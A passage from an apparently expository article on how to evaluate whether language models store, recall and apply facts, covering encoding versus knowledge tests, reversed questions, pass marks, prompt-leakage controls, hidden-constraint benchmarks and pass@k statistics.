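They sample eight replies at temperature 1, and another model judges them. $c_q$ is the number of correct replies and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. They exclude replies that are only partly right or don't give a checkable answer, so three correct replies, one incorrect reply and four excluded ones give a grade of 3/(3+1) = 0.75. The model passes a question if its grade exceeds a threshold θ, which they set at 0.5, so it needs at least five correct replies when none of the eight are excluded.

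One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, meaning that its parameters hold it, the researchers give the model the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name and let it continue. A model trained to answer questions may continue the passage in some other sensible way, so they also give it the same text with a question at the end. They turn thinking off in both tasks to keep the model from reasoning its way to the answer.

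For knowledge, the text goes away and the model faces four questions. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, in each case once in words close to Wikipedia's and once as a user might put it. If $E_f$ is the set of encoding tasks for a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ the set of knowledge questions, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{the model encodes } f \quad&\text{if}\quad g(q) > \theta \ \text{ for some } q \in E_f \\
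\text{the model knows } f \quad&\text{if}\quad g(q) > \theta \ \text{ for every } q \in Q_f
\end{aligned}
$$

The reason for "some" in one line and "every" in the other is that a single success in any context is evidence of storage, whereas knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. Calderon and colleagues then test knowledge with and without thinking, and sort the facts into five profiles:

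- **Direct recall:** the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the model encodes the fact and doesn't know it either way.
- **Encoding failure:** the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking.

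Five of their 13 models show the range, in percentages of the 2,150 facts:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
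| Gemma3-1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 knows about 95% of this material if encoding a fact counts as knowing it, 84% if the model must recall the fact but may think first, and 62% if it must recall the fact without thinking. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 fail to recall 26–34% of the facts without thinking (the researchers also give this as 25–33%) and 11–12% even with thinking. The largest Gemma model has far fewer encoding failures than the smallest but more recall failures, because it stores more facts that it can fail to recall.

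In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly, and only 5–20% of those it had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps these models retrieve facts they have already encoded.

Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones, which closed part of the gap.

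Models score lower on knowledge than on encoding partly because encoding requires passing only one of two tasks, while knowledge requires passing all four questions. A model with a 90% chance of passing any task, independently of the others, would meet the encoding test for 99% of facts and the knowledge test for only 66%, even with no particular difficulty with recall. Pass rates of 95% for popular facts and 88% for rare ones would put the two groups about 1 point apart on encoding and 21 points apart on knowledge. Real results are not independent, so these examples overstate the effect, and GPT-5's scores give a better idea of its size. GPT-5 passed both questions in Wikipedia's direction for 83% of the facts it had encoded, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from requiring both directions, but GPT-5 still failed at least one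 question in Wikipedia's direction for 17% of the encoded facts.

### Reversed questions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the difficulty with direction in *The Reversal Curse*. A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that starts from B and asks for A. "B is A" is about the smallest consequence a statement can have, so a test with reversed questions already checks for closure to a small degree. In the drug case, the reverse of "What does A do to the level of B?" is "Which drugs raise the level of B?", and a doctor might ask either.

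Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of names. Related models easily reversed a statement in the prompt, so the models could make the inference but did not make it from what they had learned in training.

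Calderon and colleagues think that even this is a problem of recall. When they offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and easier for nine. They argue that a model that had never linked the bassist to the band should struggle in this format too. But if "Love and Money" is among the options, the model may be able to work in the easier direction, from the band to the bassist, and check whether the name matches the question. It would then choose correctly without any link from the bassist to the band.

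*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives some evidence that models may store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. It examines models trained with methods that greatly reduce the reversal curse. These methods worked only if training sometimes required the model to predict the first item from the second. Even then, the fact and its reverse remained far apart inside the models, although the analysis would miss a sufficiently complicated link between them. If there are two entries, treating both directions as one fact is the evaluator's choice, and a model that fails in reverse may hold one entry securely and lack the other.

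### Wording and recognition

Calderon and colleagues compared their two wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. This is reassuring about averages, but individual facts could still pass in one wording and fail in the other, as long as about as many show the opposite pattern. That matters to an evaluator reporting on a single drug interaction.

Whether a model can state a fact can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". They had already trained one copy on other capitals in several formats, including questions and dialogue, and the other copy on those capitals only in sentences. Both could then complete the sentence for over 99% of the new countries.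 Given a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a format absent from both copies' training, the first copy answered correctly for 97.7% and the second for none. Training the second copy four times as long made no difference.

So the second copy knows all the capitals or none of them, depending on whether the test uses sentences or list entries. Large commercial models have seen requests in every common format, which is probably why Calderon and colleagues found so little. An evaluator who uses an unusual format, such as a form with fields to fill in, should check that the model can handle it with facts the model certainly has.

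The verdict also changes if the question set includes recognition, where the model only accepts or rejects an answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could judge a proposed cure before they could name it, and they retained this ability better than naming when training moved on to other material. When the researchers changed the cure in the training text, the models named the new one but accepted both. A yes-or-no test that proposed only the new cure would not have shown that the models still accepted the old one, so the set must include wrong answers, including outdated ones.

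*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split after models received extra training in a specialist field. Exact answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. Those benchmarks cover other facts, so the scores alone don't show that the models could still recognise the answers they had stopped producing.

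### The pass mark

Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they tested, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. They counted a question as a success if at least one of ten attempts was right. A note to one of their charts lists the reversed score as 28%, which is apparently the average over attempts.

Under the rule in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), a model knows a fact if the correct answer is the most frequent among ten replies. Four correct replies are enough if the other six are split three, two and one among different wrong answers. The same replies have a grade of 0.4, which is below the threshold that Calderon and colleagues use. A test that takes only the model's most likely answer might also miss the fact. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that a correct answer can be one the model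 is unlikely to give, and that training which rewards the model's rare correct answers can make such an answer the usual one without teaching the model anything new.

Changing the pass mark can reverse a finding. When Calderon and colleagues prompted three of the Gemma models to think step by step, the models more often gave at least one right answer in eight tries, but less often gave the right answer nearly every time. The main results depended less on the pass mark. At five other pass marks, the strongest models still encoded nearly everything, and at every pass mark, over 10% of facts were known only with thinking. Recall failures increased as the pass mark rose.

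All of these rules ignore which wrong answers a model gives, so they would give a low grade both to a model that consistently gives one wrong answer and to a model whose answers are scattered over all the options. *KScope* (2025) separates the two by also recording whether the answers agree with one another, and it classes the scattered case as absent knowledge. The report should distinguish them too, because a model that consistently calls the combination safe is worse for the patient on drug B than one with no settled answer.

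### What the test of storage leaves out

The benchmark contains only facts that a single Wikipedia passage states, and Calderon and colleagues warn that other material may give different results. More important for the drug case, a model doesn't have to combine premises to reach these facts. If no source in the training data mentions the interaction, there is no passage for the model to continue, so an evaluator can apply the encoding test to the two premises but not to the interaction itself. A consequence that the model works out by thinking would fall under inference without encoding. That profile covers at most about 3% of facts for any model in the study, and the researchers consider it the least reliable one because it may include educated guesses.

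The researchers also judged encoding from behaviour, without looking inside the models for the facts. Despite their screening, a model might guess the bassist from the passage, or it might fail to continue the passage although the name is somewhere in its parameters. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) draw a more cautious conclusion from a much smaller hint. They supplied only the first token of the right answer, which corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors that 16 models made on longer answers. They call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable" but don't infer from the correction alone that the model had stored the answer, because the token itself carries information.

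### Matching the definition to the claim

The lenient definition is appropriate for a claim that a model could give away hazardous knowledge. The question set should include hints that a malicious user might think of, the model should answer with thinking on, and success on any one question should count. The pass mark can be low but must be above what guessing would achieve.

By contrast, to support a claim that patients can rely on the model, the questions should be the ones patients ask, under the settings they will use, and the model should pass all of them. A threshold of 0.5 is much too low here, because a model that warned only five in eight patients about the interaction would pass.

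If the report is meant to explain a failure, the evaluator needs both definitions Calderon and colleagues use. She can test whether the model encodes each premise and whether it knows it, then ask the ordinary questions about the interaction. A model that can't recall that only one enzyme clears B has a different problem from one that recalls both premises but never connects them, and a developer would fix the two problems differently.

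Reports that make a broader claim, such as that a model knows how A and B affect patients, need Austin's definition. Under it, the evaluator fixes a list of relevant consequences before seeing any answers and counts contradictions as failures. When comparing two models, using the same questions, passing rule and threshold for both matters more than which definition is used.

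## Checking that the prompt did not supply the answer

In the drug case, the model predicts the interaction once the prompt names the enzyme. Whichever definition of knowledge the evaluator uses, she has to find out how much that prediction depended on the enzyme's name. A prompt can supply part of an answer in several ways, and a control that detects one may miss another.

| What the prompt does | In the drug case | Control |
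|---|---|---|
| Names the missing link | "Think about the enzyme that clears B" | Add a sentence of the same length and form that doesn't identify the enzyme |
| Narrows the options | "Does the level of B rise, fall or stay the same?" | Ask the open question, and also suggest a wrong answer |
| Signals that something is wrong | "Are you sure?", after the model has called the combination safe | Ask it after right answers too, and count how many the model gives up |
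| Raises general caution | "Check carefully, because the patient is frail" | Use the same words about two drugs that don't interact |

The top row uses a matched control prompt, which has the same length and form as the test prompt but omits its informative content. Without this control, the evaluator can't tell whether an effect comes from naming the enzyme or just from adding another sentence about drugs.

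### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five consistently got it right.

As in the drug case, every model can state the premises, but the question's wording draws attention to something else, here the short distance. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the unstated requirement a hidden constraint. They point out that a model may answer "drive" only because that is its usual answer to questions of this kind. One can check by asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Walking is now the sensible choice, so a model that still recommends driving was probably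 not responding to the constraint when it answered "drive" to the original question.

They found a model of this kind among seven with downloadable parameters. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive" for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that fully applied the constraint would favour driving to the car wash by about the same margin at every distance, but none of the seven did. In all of them, the probability of walking relative to driving fell with distance in much the same way on both trips, and the constraint only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six wordings of the car wash question, but it hardly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough. An evaluator who had asked only about the car wash would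 have overestimated how well the model applied the constraint.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested which kinds of prompt bring out the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 20 times under each condition. It never recommended driving when given only the question, and did so 6 times when given facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway. With an instruction to write out the situation, task, action and result, but no new facts, it recommended driving 17 times. The model described the task as being about the car in all 17 of those replies, and as being about the person in the other three. This suggests that the model already had the information it needed and that the instruction helped it connect that information. But Jo did not test a version in which walking was right, so part of the improvement may have come from the instruction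 making the model more likely to recommend driving in general.

Jo also followed up wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked. When the original prompt was the bare question, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo concedes that this follow-up is leading and suggests "Are you sure?" as a neutral one. That question is better, but it still hints at a mistake, so it needs the control in the table above.

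### Four versions of each question

In August 2026, Li and colleagues published a larger experiment with 14 models and 100 everyday scenarios, drawn from the benchmark in the original March version of *The Model Says Walk*. Each scenario came in four versions. An item about moving a couch, from the benchmark's later revision, shows how they differ:

- The original mentions a couch and leaves it to the model to work out that nobody can carry it alone.
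- With the constraint removed, the couch becomes a lamp.
- With the constraint stated, the prompt adds that the couch is far too heavy to carry.
- With a matched filler, the prompt adds instead that the couch has a light grey cover.

If Acc is the share of right answers, two differences summarise the results:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{conservative bias} &= \text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{removed}} \\
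\text{salience-adjusted hint gain} &= \text{Acc}_{\text{stated}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{filler}}
\end{aligned}
$$

A positive bias means the model does better when the cautious answer is right. Li and colleagues treat a bias above 0.10 as a sign that the model applies constraints too freely. The hint gain compares two prompts that both contain an extra sentence, so it should reflect the sentence's content, not just its presence.

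A bias of zero is no proof of good reasoning, because a model that tosses a coin has a bias of zero too. *The Model Says Walk* therefore uses selectivity, which is the rate of cautious answers when the constraint applies minus the rate when it doesn't. With two possible answers, this equals the two accuracies added together, minus one:

$$S = \text{Acc}_{\text{original}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{removed}} - 1$$

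| Invented model | Original | Removed | Bias | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Never cautious | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the constraint | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Selectivity is the better basis for an attribution, and the bias shows which kind of mistake a model tends to make. Here are six of the 14 models:

| Model | Original | Removed | Bias | Stated | Filler | Hint gain |
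|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 0.792 | 0.505 | +0.287 | 0.926 | 0.632 | +0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.886 | 0.604 | +0.282 | 0.923 | 0.833 | +0.090 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.907 | 0.779 | +0.128 | 0.910 | 0.889 | +0.021 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.822 | 0.792 | +0.030 | 0.938 | 0.723 | +0.215 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.771 | 0.766 | +0.005 | 0.932 | 0.667 | +0.265 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.686 | 0.872 | −0.186 | 0.857 | 0.627 | +0.230 |

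Seven models had a bias above +0.10. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got 89% of the original items right but only 60% of those without the constraint, so habit may partly explain many of its right answers on the originals. Two models, both from the GPT-OSS family, were biased in the opposite direction, and five were roughly balanced.

Hint gains ranged from +0.021 for Gemini 3 Pro to +0.294 for Llama-4, but the filler inflated them by lowering accuracy in all 14 models. Llama-4's accuracy rose by 0.134 when the prompt stated the constraint and fell by 0.160 when it contained the filler, so more than half of its hint gain comes from the drop with the filler. Li and colleagues take Gemini 3 Pro's low figure to show that extra text alone can account for a large apparent gain, but stating the constraint had improved this model's accuracy by only 0.003, so there was hardly any gain to account for.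 An evaluator should compare the hint with both the filler and the original prompt.

To find out how strong a hint has to be, Li and colleagues also built a hint ladder for six models. It has five levels, from the original question to something close to an outright statement of the constraint, and every level above the lowest has three matched controls. The measure at each level is the accuracy with the hint minus the accuracy with the best control:

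$$\text{gap}_i = \text{Acc}(L_i) - \max_{c}\, \text{Acc}(L_i^{c})$$

The minimum effective hint is the lowest level at which this gap exceeds 0.10. The gap passed that threshold by level 2 for models with a strong cautious bias, and by level 3 for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4. Results for the controls stayed within 0.04 of those for the original question.

A ladder of hints for the drug case could start with "Consider how the body handles each drug", go on to "Consider the enzymes involved" and "Consider the enzyme that clears B", and end with "A blocks the enzyme that clears B". This is more useful than a single hint to a reader worried about misuse, because almost anyone might think of the first hint. Every prompt has to end with the same question. In the March benchmark, the question in the most explicit version of the car wash item changed from whether to walk or drive to how to get the car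 there, which changed the task as well as the hint.

### When the pairs or the grading are at fault

The two prompts in a paired test should differ as little as possible apart from the constraint being tested. *The Model Says Walk* revised its benchmark in July 2026 and reported that only 4 of 100 old rewrites met its new standard for a minimal change. The two versions in the old pairs differed in length by ten words on average, so a model could have been reacting to many things besides the constraint. The revised benchmark has 100 new pairs, most of which differ by a word or two, and it includes a pair only if human raters preferred opposite actions in the two versions.

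On the new pairs, all ten models tested were biased towards caution. With the constraint removed, the models still chose the cautious action in 12–39% of trials, compared with 10% for the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the original items but came fourth when both versions counted. Some models' bias was quite different from the August figures. GPT-OSS-120B's went from −0.19 to +0.11, and GPT-5.4's from +0.03 to +0.22. The fillers now did almost no harm, and the gains from hints shrank to between −0.01 and +0.16. The new test also made models choose between two labelled options, so the pairs may not explain the whole difference. Still, an evaluator with loosely matched pairs shouldn't report even the direction of a model's bias with much confidence.

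Hints can mislead the grader as well. In the same revision, GPT-5.4 graded answers from all ten models, including its own, once with only the question, the right answer and the reply, and once with an added note about the constraint in the original item. It made no mistakes on 480 replies without the note, but with the note it rejected 95 of the 96 correct answers to items where the constraint no longer applied. A model that grades paired items should therefore get separate instructions for each version.

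In the August experiment, Li and colleagues gave four models between 256 and 16,384 tokens to think before answering. Even at the smallest setting, the bias rose from +0.28 to +0.85 for Claude Opus 4.6, from +0.03 to +0.57 for GPT-5.4, from +0.13 to +0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro and from +0.09 to +0.66 for DeepSeek-R1. More thinking made little further difference. Li and colleagues explain that the models bring up the constraint while thinking, whether or not it applies, and this leads them to the cautious answer.

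That is plausible, but there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. DeepSeek-R1 always thinks and has no adjustable limit, so the setting changed nothing for this model, yet its bias rose as much as the others'. One of the accuracies in the detailed results is negative, which is impossible. In the revised benchmark, instructing four models to think step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013, and three of those models were also in the August experiment's thinking test. A grader that enforced the constraint everywhere would produce the August pattern, but neither paper establishes that this happened. Until someone repeats the test, it is sensible to run the version without the consequence under the same thinking setting as the main test.

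The revised benchmark also offers a way to score any change to a prompt, including a hint. If $p_A$ is the rate of cautious answers when the constraint applies and $p_R$ the rate when it doesn't, the change in selectivity is

$$\Delta S = \Delta p_A - \Delta p_R$$

Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource was unavailable barely changed its answers to the original items, but it made the model much more cautious about the other items, and selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. A test with only the original items would not have shown this.

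The four-version design is incomplete because it adds the hint only to items where the constraint applies. This is unavoidable for a statement such as "the couch is too heavy to carry", but "Think about the enzyme that clears B" makes sense for any pair of drugs. Suppose this hint raises the share of replies with a warning from 10% to 80% for drugs that interact, and from 5% to 60% for drugs that don't. Selectivity, the difference between the two shares, improves by only 15 points, although warnings for interacting drugs rise by 70 points.

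### Evidence from inside two models

Li and colleagues conclude that models usually have the constraint but fail to use it. Their evidence comes partly from two models they could examine internally, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to distinguish original items from those with the constraint removed. At the best layer, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

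A probe's success doesn't show that the model has understood anything, because the two versions of the prompt contain different words and the probe may just be detecting those. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The researchers therefore tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took the activations at the end of a prompt that stated the constraint, inserted them at the same place while the model processed the original prompt, and measured how much the model shifted from the tempting wrong answer toward the right one.

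In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the right answer by 6.4 nats, which multiplies its odds against the wrong answer by about 590. On items where walking was right, the right answer lost only 0.8 nats. It should have lost much more if the patch had just carried the answer "drive". In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch had almost no effect (−0.07 nats), although the probe had worked there too.

The Qwen result is good evidence that this model can use the constraint selectively once it is active, but weaker evidence that the model had worked out the constraint from the original prompt. The patch came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so it was another hint, given inside the model instead of in the text. The failure in GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret, because the researchers patched one layer at a time and the information might need to enter at several.

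### Starting the answer for the model

The smallest useful hint may be the beginning of the answer. Sok and colleagues gave 16 models only the first token of longer answers, which corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors. The benefit depends on which token the model receives. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7–15 points, while the right one raised it by 9–23 points on the same questions. In the smaller Llama model, a neutral opening such as "Given the question, my answer is" changed accuracy by less than a point.

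The right token still gives information away. In an example from Sok and colleagues, someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing any Olympic history.

Sok and colleagues checked whether the cue gave away the answer by crossing the cues. For two questions with answers of the same kind, such as Paris and London, each question is asked once with "P" and once with "L". Each cue is then right for one question and wrong for the other, so any effect of the token itself cancels out. They used only questions where the right start was not among the model's own leading candidates, and compared starts that the model had considered about equally likely. If the cue only gave away information, the model should continue the right and wrong starts with equal confidence.

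Either cue usually changed the answer. Llama-3.1 8B, for instance, changed 74% of its answers after the right cue and 78% after the wrong one. But the four models in this test continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a model always favours the right start when it recognises it, and otherwise favours either at random, these figures mean that the models recognised the right start for 20–33% of the questions. So the models do recognise some right starts, but only for a minority of the questions, and we can't tell from the test which ones.

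Sampled reasoning without any cue supports the same conclusion. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned step by step 16 times per question, it reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. However, recognising a right start is much easier than finding one. When Llama-3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters and kept the continuation it was most confident in, it gained little, because it was usually more confident in its own wrong start.

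An evaluator can also cross hints in the drug case by taking two pairs of interacting drugs that depend on different enzymes and asking about each pair twice, once naming its own enzyme and once naming the other pair's. If the model predicts the interaction equally often with either name, then mentioning an enzyme, whether or not it is the right one, is probably enough to prompt a warning.

### Prompts and training that teach

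An evaluator who writes the hints herself can read them, but it is harder to see what a prompt contains when a program has searched for the wording that works best. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* studied this with BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. Handwritten prompts brought out 31.1% of the facts in a test set, and the best optimised prompts brought out 48.6%. The higher score does not by itself show that BERT had stored many more facts than previously thought, because the search may have put information about the answers into the prompts.

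However, the search had used about a thousand example facts for each type of question. None of them was in the test, but they still helped predict the answers. A program that used only these examples, and always gave the most common answer, scored 17.3%. One that also used the words in each name scored 24.6%, since it could learn, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Zhong and colleagues then optimised prompts for a network with random parameters, which had learned no facts, and still got some right answers. Their method also did best on the facts that such controls missed, so part of the improvement was probably genuine. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) reported that it was still unclear how much of the benefit of optimised prompts came from knowledge that the prompts had added.

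An evaluator can adapt the idea of the random network to the drug case by asking an ordinary model about drugs that don't exist, since she can't easily ask a model with random parameters about enzymes. If the model predicts an interaction between two invented drugs once the prompt mentions an enzyme, the hint alone can produce the answer without the premises. If she tried many wordings and kept the best, she should also test that wording on drug pairs she didn't use to choose it.

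Developers sometimes train a model further to bring out an ability that prompts don't bring out. This raises the same doubt on a larger scale, since the training may have supplied the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes an already accessible behaviour more likely from training that adds new behaviour. You can't tell which has happened from the type of training alone, because good enough demonstrations can teach a model things it would never have produced, and rewards may only strengthen what it could already do.

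Scores before and after training don't settle it either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much usable information the model takes in from the training examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its answer, and $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model just before it trains on that example. The loss $\ell$, measured in bits, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so it is higher when the model gave that answer a lower probability. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The formula adds up how much higher the model's loss was during training than it is at the end.

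Suppose two models train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start at 50% confidence in the right answer, a loss of 1 bit per question, and end at about 93%, a loss of 0.1 bits. One jumps to 93% after 5 questions, having absorbed about 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits from the answers. The other jumps after 80 questions, having absorbed 72 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the training is much more likely to have merely brought out an existing ability in the model that absorbed 4.5 bits.

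The measure has no agreed cutoff, and Donoway and colleagues develop it with simplified examples. They note that learning the format of the answers also takes bits. A low total doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because a crude rule takes few bits to learn. If all the drug pairs in training interact, a model can learn to say yes every time with very few bits.

Other signs are suggestive at best. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model on the code numbers of medical terms, and the model learned a code sooner if it had already shown stronger traces of knowing it. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), an update with about 0.03% as many adjustable parameters as full training recovered 73–90% of full training's performance on reasoning tasks. So small an update seems unlikely to have built the whole ability, but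 in a model with ten billion parameters it would still contain three million numbers, which is more than enough to store a few facts about enzymes.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that take little effort and can settle the question. Suppose the evaluator wants to claim that the model, given the enzyme's name, can work out the interaction from premises it already has.

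1. She reads the prompt and the earlier conversation. If they contain the consequence, the test can't support the claim. If they contain both premises, it shows only that the model can draw the inference.
2. She repeats the hinted question with drugs that don't interact, and grades each version by its own right answer. If the model warns about these drugs as often as about A and B, its right answer reflects general caution, and the claim fails.
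3. She asks the hinted question about invented drugs. If the model predicts an interaction just as often, it doesn't need the premises to give the answer, and the claim fails.
4. She replaces the hint with a matched filler, and then with the name of another enzyme. If either works as well as the right name, the model may still have the premises, but she can no longer say that it needed this hint.
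5. She weakens the hint step by step and records the lowest level that still beats its controls.
6. If she or a program searched for the wording, or trained the model further, she repeats the test with new drug pairs, both interacting and not. If selectivity doesn't improve there, the earlier success came from the search or the training and doesn't count. If it does improve after training, the claim holds only for the trained model, unless there is separate evidence that the training added little.

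## Measuring whether the answer is stable

Even if a prompt passes these checks, the model may predict the interaction only because of a lucky sample or the particular phrasing. Before crediting the model with a disposition, the evaluator has to check whether it gives the same answer when she samples again, rewords the question, asks it after a different conversation or disputes the reply.

### Counting successes

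If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ on every try, and no try affects another, its average accuracy is $p$. Evaluators also use two measures that cover $k$ tries together. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success, and pass^k is the probability that every try succeeds:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{pass@}k &= 1-(1-p)^k \\
\text{pass}^k &= p^k
\end{aligned}
$$

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that average accuracy describes a typical single attempt, pass@k shows whether a task can be solved with retries, and pass^k shows whether success is consistent.

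The measures can differ widely. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will appear at least once in 100 tries with probability 0.994, while one that it gives 90% of the time will appear in all of 8 tries with probability 0.43. Guessing also scores well on pass@k. If the question is whether the level of B rises, falls or stays the same, a model that picks at random will be right at least once in 8 tries with probability 0.96. A high pass@k therefore means little until the evaluator has compared it with pass@k on drugs that don't interact.

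The right measure depends on whether anyone will notice a wrong answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, recommend measuring whether at least one attempt succeeds (pass@k) when failures are easy to detect and retry, and whether every attempt succeeds (pass^k) when failures may go unnoticed. A malicious user who can test replies can keep trying until one works. If he can't tell the five or so right replies in 100 from the wrong ones, he has gained much less than you would expect from a pass@100 of 0.994. Patients usually ask once and can't check the reply, so average accuracy and pass^k matter more for them.

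In practice the evaluator doesn't know $p$. She has $n$ replies, of which $c$ are correct, and can work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ replies would have succeeded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formulas:

$$
\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}
$$

If 7 of 20 replies are correct, 1,287 of the 15,504 possible sets of five replies contain no correct reply, so pass@5 is about 0.92. In 21 of the sets, all five replies are correct, so pass^5 is about 0.001. The formulas assume that earlier tries don't affect later ones, so each try needs a new conversation.

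Average accuracy can also hide how a model's successes are distributed across tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran recent models eight times on each auditing task. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed almost the same share of attempts, 29% and 28%, but Gemini passed all eight attempts on 18% of the tasks and Kimi on practically none. If Gemini had had a 28% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on about 4 tasks in 100,000. Gemini must therefore pass some tasks almost every time and usually fail many others, while Kimi's successes are more scattered.

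### Why wordings matter more than samples

The same two patterns can appear across different wordings of a single question. In the drug case, for example, the evaluator writes 10 wordings of the open question, which doesn't name the enzyme, and samples 20 replies to each. Of the 200 replies, 70 predict the interaction. These counts and the three breakdowns below are invented.

| Pattern | Correct replies out of 20, by wording | Within-wording correlation | 95% margin |
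|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording works about a third of the time | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | about 0 | 7 points |
| Wordings differ by degrees | 19, 16, 14, 10, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | about 0.5 | 21 points |
| A few wordings always work | 20, 20, 20, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | about 0.9 | 28 points |

Each pattern gives an accuracy of 35%. The within-wording correlation $r$ measures how much more alike two replies to the same wording are than two replies to different wordings. It is 0 when the wording makes no difference and 1 when each wording either always produces a correct answer or never does, in which case a second reply to the same wording adds no information.

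The usual margin of error treats all 200 replies as independent. To correct it, statisticians divide the number of replies by the design effect, which depends on $r$ and on the number $m$ of replies per wording. With a correlation of 0.5,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{design effect} &= 1+(m-1)\,r = 1+19\times 0.5 = 10.5 \\
\text{effective sample} &= 200/10.5 \approx 19 \\
\text{95\% margin} &= 1.96\sqrt{0.35\times 0.65/19} \approx 0.21
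\end{aligned}
$$

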